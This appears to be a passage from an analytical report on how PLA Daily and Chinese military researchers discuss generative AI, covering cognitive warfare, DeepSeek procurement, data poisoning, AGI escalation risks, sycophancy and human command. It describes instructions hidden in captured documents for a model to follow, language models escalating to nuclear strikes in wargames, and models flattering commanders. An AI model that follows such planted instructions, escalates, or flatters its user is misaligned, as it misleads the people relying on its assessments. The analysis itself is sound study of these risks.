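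Such suspicion was already common in Chinese writing. In *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*, Crain introduced a 2023 article by Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu that accused Washington of using journalism, official statements and social media to undermine China's ideological stability. Chen and Xu extended the accusation to a new product. If their reasoning is right, it applies equally to a Chinese chatbot used abroad.

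### Wang and He's advice to the PLA

Wang and He wanted the PLA to publish its account of an event first, because first impressions last and opponents would then have to defend themselves. They advised it to speak in ways the audience would find sympathetic, with less "indoctrination". They also recommended mixing truth and falsehood to make claims hard for the enemy to check, using new technology to tailor messages to their targets, and taking an indirect approach where a direct one would fail. Irene Zhang thought this advice showed the influence of the united front, the Party's long-established work of winning over people outside its ranks.

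Some of this advice conflicts. An audience that discovers it has been deceived is less likely to sympathize with the next message, so the falsehoods would endanger the goodwill that Wang and He wanted to build.

Wang and He mentioned ChatGPT only as proof that AI was changing the world. For profiling opponents, they listed big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to a network) and blockchain (a type of shared digital record). Blockchain is a strange tool for studying someone's psychology, and the list reads more like a collection of fashionable terms than a design. The essay is good evidence that PLA Daily was willing to print open advocacy of deception, but poor evidence of a plan to deceive people with chatbots.

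A patent is stronger evidence of interest in generated material. According to Haver, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy applied in April 2024 to patent a cognitive warfare system built around Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and received the patent a year later. The same arms-industry institute also patented a model for military intelligence. Haver noted that covert Chinese networks have used generative AI in online influence campaigns, although this does not show that the PLA ran them.

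### The call for Chinese technology

Chen and Xu concluded that China had to improve its own innovation and product development in strategic information systems, because a strong voice in cognitive confrontation requires strong technology. Wang Wenbo reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in his commentary for Jun Zhengping Studio.

Wang Wenbo began with the US Central Intelligence Agency's announcement that it would use generative AI, and accused the United States of wanting to stir up "color revolutions", popular uprisings that Beijing blames on Western interference. He then turned to 1937, when Japanese troops reached the Lugou Bridge outside Beijing. He wrote that China had missed the era of engines and generators, and that a country that lets a technological "generation gap" open up will be beaten.

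He claimed that Reuters had released deepfakes and offered this as a precedent for the threat. Irene Zhang corrected the claim, explaining that Reuters, a Western news agency, had exposed fakes. The correction undermines his accusation that the West had already used deepfakes in this way, but it does not affect his historical argument.

The worries raised by Chen and Xu and by Wang Wenbo call for different remedies. China can block foreign chatbots to keep them from influencing Chinese users, in which case it needs domestic models mainly so that its people have something else to use. But if the danger is falling behind, blocking them does not help, and China needs models as good as America's. Civilian scholars at Huaqiao University also made the broader case in an article that CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World*, arguing that leadership in AI would affect productivity, technical standards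 and control of information, and therefore the distribution of power between countries.

### Baughman's objection

In his August 2023 survey, Josh Baughman doubted that domestic models would serve China as well as their advocates hoped. Chinese rules introduced that year required chatbots' output to support "socialist core values". The Washington Times quoted him as saying that if generative AI must match what the Party considers true, some of its information "could be severely tainted or compromised".

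Baughman's objection and Chen and Xu's argument both assume that those who build a model put their values into it. Chen and Xu cannot easily accept this for OpenAI and deny it for a Chinese company. A commander needs an accurate forecast, and one that fits the Party's values may be wrong, even if Chen and Xu consider those values correct.

How much the objection matters depends on the task. Censorship is unlikely to spoil an estimate of a brigade's fuel use, but it could seriously distort an assessment of whether the people of Taiwan would resist an invasion or whether Japan would join a war. The PLA could also train a model for internal use that does not follow the rules for public chatbots, but Haver expects developers to favour ideologically compliant models because these are easier to sell to the military. Haver also warns that a model trained on biased intelligence reports will reproduce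 the bias. Chinese intelligence services reportedly tend to assume the worst of foreigners, and a model that reinforced this tendency could contribute to an overreaction in a crisis.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argued that subordinates in China's system already adjust intelligence to suit their leaders. An AI model would add to the problem if commanders treated its answers as neutral calculations. They may know which of their officers are afraid to bring bad news, but they have less experience spotting similar distortions in software.

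### DeepSeek

When PLA Daily printed the 2023 essays, Chinese military researchers had few strong domestic models to work with, and some adapted Meta's Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reported complaints that the shortage of Chinese-language data limited Llama's handling of Chinese expressions and their cultural context. This was a more practical version of Chen and Xu's point about the 0.1 per cent. Llama's licence also prohibited military use, but the researchers used it anyway.

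The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Jia and Wang called its technology competitive and stressed its very low training cost. DeepSeek let others download the models, so the PLA could run them on its own computers.

The military quickly sought to use DeepSeek. Haver found the first mention of it in military and defence-industry purchasing documents in February 2025 and more than 150 by late May, far more than for rival Chinese models. Some documents produced several mentions, so there were fewer purchases than mentions. In October, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of separate documents from the previous six months that requested tools based on DeepSeek. These were a tiny fraction of the notices on the PLA's purchasing platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies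 won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

PLA researchers welcomed what Jamestown calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning control over the models a country depends on. Some of their technical claims should be treated with caution. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology said DeepSeek used about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, and another study said it was an eighth of GPT-4's size and small enough for a drone. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons rest on estimates. But experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was far too large for small uncrewed platforms.

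The praise for DeepSeek that Jamestown collected comes mainly from conference papers and technical journals. It shows what military engineers thought and is not evidence of PLA Daily's position.

DeepSeek answered much of the call for a capable Chinese model, but it did not remove every foreign influence. According to press reports that Haver cites, OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models partly on the output of OpenAI's models. If that is true, Chen and Xu's reasoning implies that DeepSeek may have absorbed some American values. Baughman's objection applies more strongly to DeepSeek than to Llama, because a Chinese company has to satisfy Chinese censors. A domestic model also did not end China's dependence on scarce hardware. Jamestown reported that shortages of computing power and training chips were still holding the country back.

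## Doubts about reliability and the insistence on human command

Chinese models have most of the same technical weaknesses as American ones. PLA Daily contributors described many of these weaknesses within months of ChatGPT's release, and the newspaper usually argued that a human commander must therefore make the final decision.

### The technical doubts of 2023

On 14 April 2023, Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe raised four problems: armies have little data from real combat, much of it is poorly labelled, large models need expensive computing power, and nobody can see how a model reached its answer.

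The PLA is still short of combat data because it last fought a major war in 1979, and exercises mostly produce data about the kind of war their designers expected. Data from recent foreign wars helps, but it reflects other armies' equipment and tactics, and the most useful records are secret.

According to Takagi, contributors pointed out that reconnaissance and intercepted communications arrive without labels identifying what each item shows, such as "tank" on a photograph, and that enemy camouflage mixes false data with true. The lack of labels is a serious difficulty for software that recognises vehicles, but less so for chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Developers still need experts to write or grade examples when they train a chatbot for military work.

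The computing needed for any given level of ability has become much cheaper, but the strongest models still need a great deal of it, and China is short of advanced chips. A field headquarters running on a generator with a poor data link may be limited to a small model. Opacity also largely remains a problem, though its form has changed. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out whatever actually decided the answer, so a staff officer cannot treat it as a full record.

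Zeng Zilin warned in May 2023 about poisoned training data. An enemy could plant false material where developers collect their text, and the model might then learn the wrong range for a missile. Before ChatGPT was released, a PLA Daily (2020) article on the risks of military AI had already called algorithms fragile in the face of "poisonous data". The risk is more serious now because models read web pages and documents while they work. An enemy who cannot reach the training data can hide an instruction in a document that the PLA is likely to capture, and hope that the model follows it.

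Takagi also reports the claim that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. "Random" was too strong even in 2023. A model asked about an unfamiliar subject usually gives a plausible answer based on related subjects. This is more dangerous than a random answer, which a commander would notice. The models of 2026 are also far better at problems whose solutions they have never seen.

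Specialised work can still expose gaps in language models' training and reasoning. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that Chinese researchers who adapted Llama were concerned that its training data was mostly general-purpose. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that Donovan, an American military system, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, which a staff needs to work out when a column will reach a bridge. However, Donovan is only one system, and ordinary route-planning software could do some of that work for it.

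PLA Daily made a subtler objection in an article that People's Daily Online reposted on 5 November 2026. It accepted that AI had made the battlefield more transparent, but argued that uncertainty remained in command and was now hidden in every link of the chain. Staff can see that a patrol has failed to report, but they cannot easily see where a model has filled the gap with a guess.

### Takagi's verdict

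Takagi's survey shows that the newspaper regularly published such doubts in its writing on AI. The 132 articles on military AI made up about 36 per cent of the theory articles he read from 2023. His counts for the four main uses total 91, so at least 41 of the 132 fall outside them.

He wrote that "many" articles raised dangers but gave no figure, so the survey cannot show whether doubt or enthusiasm was more common. Beyond chatbots, contributors feared that unmanned weapons would escape control or start a war by accident, and that fighting would move faster than political leaders could decide.

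Some American experts had suggested that Chinese theorists overlooked such weaknesses. Takagi concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of them and that its discussion resembled the American one. In his account, the PLA was betting on AI anyway because it expected AI to create new forms of war in which today's problems would matter less.

Contributors gave two main reasons for the bet. One was that a large enough model with enough data might suddenly gain new abilities, as they thought ChatGPT had, so it would be a mistake to judge AI by its present faults. The other was the maxim that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them, which implied that an army that waited for the technology to mature would have to fight by somebody else's rules.

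They also used an analogy with London in the early twentieth century, where 300,000 horses left manure on the streets until the motor car replaced them. But cars solved that problem because they produce no manure, whereas a new form of war would still involve an enemy who lies. False data would remain a problem, and an army that relied more on machines might suffer more from it.

Takagi did not predict whether the bet would succeed. He recalled that air-power theorists of the 1920s wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars. He also noted that Germany beat France in 1940 with fewer and worse tanks because it had a better theory of how to use them.

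### Rong and Hu on artificial general intelligence

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University (Rong and Hu, 2025). It began with the common view that large models are only "enabling" tools, which make existing weapons work better. Rong and Hu granted that cyberwarfare had once raised similar hopes and disappointed them, but they thought AGI would be different because it would react faster and know more than people, and above all because it would speed up scientific progress. An army with AGI would then keep getting new weapons as well as better versions of its old ones.

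They next considered whether AGI might prevent war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when one side misjudges the other's strength or will, so better intelligence should mean fewer wars. Rong and Hu agreed that AGI could prevent many misjudgements. But they thought its opacity would add an "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident enough to gamble.

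Their argument about striking first is more worrying. If AGI gives the attacker a large advantage, waiting becomes dangerous even for a state that doesn't want war, because its rival may attack first. The rival knows this and has the same reason to hurry. PLA Daily had reached a similar conclusion in its 2020 article based on speed alone, arguing that AI lets one side decide faster, which leaves the other less time to respond.

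The argument depends on whether a first strike would work. A state that can still retaliate from hidden submarines has much less reason to rush. AGI might help an attacker find the submarines or help the defender hide them. Rong and Hu supported their assumption mainly with the speed and numbers of autonomous weapons, which is little evidence of whether a first strike could destroy forces built to survive one.

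They also saw a dilemma over whether to let AGI fire weapons. Refusing would make AGI a much weaker deterrent, they wrote, but agreeing would let machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. The loss of deterrence looks overstated, since nuclear deterrence has rested on human decisions for decades. Waiting for a human order weakens deterrence only if an attack could destroy the weapons, or kill the people who control them, before anyone can give the order.

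As evidence of the danger, Rong and Hu cited wargame research "at Cornell University" in which large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. The article's translator traced the research to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming initiative. Journalists had mistakenly credited Cornell because it hosts the preprint site where the paper was posted. All five models in the study escalated conflicts, and some launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a strike in a game harms nobody, so the study is better evidence for caution than for what a current model would do with real weapons.

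Rong and Hu doubted that people could control an intelligence greater than their own. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. Yet they concluded that AI must remain under human control, partly because people might misuse it in a moment of passion. The translator found this reason strange, since the risk of human misuse hardly supports leaving people in charge. The only methods of control they offered were oversight and "aligning" AI with human values.

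Foreign readers disagree about how much such writing reveals, partly because *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out the ambiguity in June 2025 and saw little evidence of a state-led Chinese drive for AGI, though he lacked insight into the defence sector. Four months later, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator objected that much of Johnson's evidence fitted the "general-purpose" reading better.

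The ambiguity matters less in Rong and Hu's article, which spelled out the Chinese term once and then used the English letters "AGI". The editor's note defined AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But the article also called large language models "a representative form of AGI", which blurs the distinction between future human-level AI and existing chatbots. The translator found no visible follow-up to the article's argument in the PLA's later writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying and connecting systems.

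### AI sycophancy

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily described AI sycophancy as a "severe threat" to military operations. Liu reported that the newspaper blamed how developers train models and the feedback users give them. This could create an "information cocoon", in which a model reinforces a commander's prejudices, distorts its assessments and ignores alternatives to a choice already made. PLA Daily warned that this would make miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely as generative AI spread through command, intelligence and wargaming.

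The explanation is sound. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers then adjust the original model to score well with it. People often cannot check the facts in an answer but can tell whether it agrees with them.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a chatbot, without anyone intending it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model will score agreement slightly higher. Because the developers train the chatbot to score highly, it may end up agreeing more than 55 per cent of the time. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds of 55 to 45 are raised to a power that depends on how hard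 the developers push for reward. With a power of ten, a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree about 88 per cent of the time.

Suppose, for example, that the commander of the brigade at the river crossing tells the model, "I want to shell the halted column now," and asks for an assessment. A new drone picture shows the vehicles' engines running, which suggests the column is about to move. The model's reply calls the plan sound, stresses the radio complaint about fuel, and mentions the engines in its last line.

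The commander was 60 per cent sure of the plan before asking. If the model endorses 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, its approval should raise that confidence to 82 per cent. If it is sycophantic and endorses 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones, its approval should raise it only to 61 per cent. The reply could be identical in both cases, and a commander who mistakes the second model for the first will order the shelling with 82 per cent confidence when only 61 per cent is justified.

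A staff officer can easily test this by opening a new session and telling the model that the commander prefers to stay hidden. If the model endorses that plan just as strongly, its approval is almost no evidence that a plan is good. Asking for an assessment of all three plans without revealing a preference would be better still, though a model that has processed the commander's earlier messages may infer it.

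Experimental evidence supports part of PLA Daily's warning. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, people who asked a flattering AI about personal conflicts became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery. Personal conflicts are very different from battle, and officers have staffs who can argue with them, but the study gives no reason to expect people to notice flattery and discount it.

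Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, described automation bias, in which a commander defers to the machine. This is the opposite of sycophancy, in which the machine produces answers that agree with the commander. Both failures leave the headquarters without a real second opinion, though it appears to have one.

### The commander's final say

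Requiring a human to decide does little against sycophancy, since the commander in the example did decide. PLA Daily has nevertheless repeated this requirement for years. In 2018, a contributor called the human the "leading factor" in war. On New Year's Eve 2024, the newspaper argued that AI should enhance human decision-makers and could not replace them because it lacked self-awareness, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), the same article favoured having humans plan and AI execute, with commanders making the final decisions to guard against errors in a "black box".

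Yang Lan gave a more detailed version in PLA Daily on 20 October 2026. Yang wrote that machines should sift reports, simulate plans and warn of risks, while people should set the goals, approve the final plan and decide on major changes and the deployment of core forces. Yang summarized this as people setting the direction, machines running the simulations and people deciding.

The principle is also official policy. On 11 March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that letting algorithms control life and death erodes ethical restraints and responsibility in war. His statement carries more authority than a signed essay, although he was answering a question about American military AI and so was also criticising a rival.

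PLA Daily contributors give two main reasons for keeping humans in command. The first is that AI lacks originality and cannot adapt as a commander can, an argument that has already become less convincing as models have improved. The second is that only a person can answer for an order that kills people, and better software does not change that. But responsibility means little if the commander cannot influence the result. Some PLA Daily articles support letting machines act alone within limits while the commander keeps the power to intervene. If a drone swarm acts within seconds, the commander may not have time to do so.

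Lim counted the articles in which the newspaper says explicitly that the commander has the last word on operations using AI. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the count rose from 4.7 to 6.1 for every 100 articles on AI.

The promise therefore grew slightly faster than the enthusiasm. Much of its growth is explained by the increase in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same period. If the promise had grown at the same rate, Lim would have found about 135 articles containing it in 2025. Lim found about 18 more, a small difference given that "roughly tripled" is an approximation.

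Lim sorted the articles by keywords and nearby phrases, without anyone reading and classifying each one. The counts show how often the newspaper used certain language, but they cannot distinguish an essay that argues for human command from one that adds a stock phrase at the end. They also miss any article that makes the point in words the search didn't cover.

Lim argues more broadly that Xi is removing the commanders the promise depends on. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim described them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field, was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the Commission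 in 2022. The post of joint staff chief was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

Lim argues that Xi is purging commanders and turning to AI because he does not fully trust his officers' competence and hopes that machines will compensate. The PLA does contradict itself at the top, where it praises experienced judgement while losing the people who have it. The evidence about Xi's motive is weaker, because AI coverage was already growing years before these two men fell, and many modern armies want AI without purging their generals. Changes in the Commission also do not show how many capable officers remain in the brigades, where commanders would make many of the decisions that contributors describe.

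PLA Daily is ambivalent about experience. On 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng complained in the newspaper that some units had received new equipment but still planned by old experience and old habits. He wrote that the PLA had to race its rivals to work out how to prepare for intelligentized war. He also warned that systems do not become fighting power if they stay in laboratories and on display stands, and he wanted units to test them in realistic training against an opponent.
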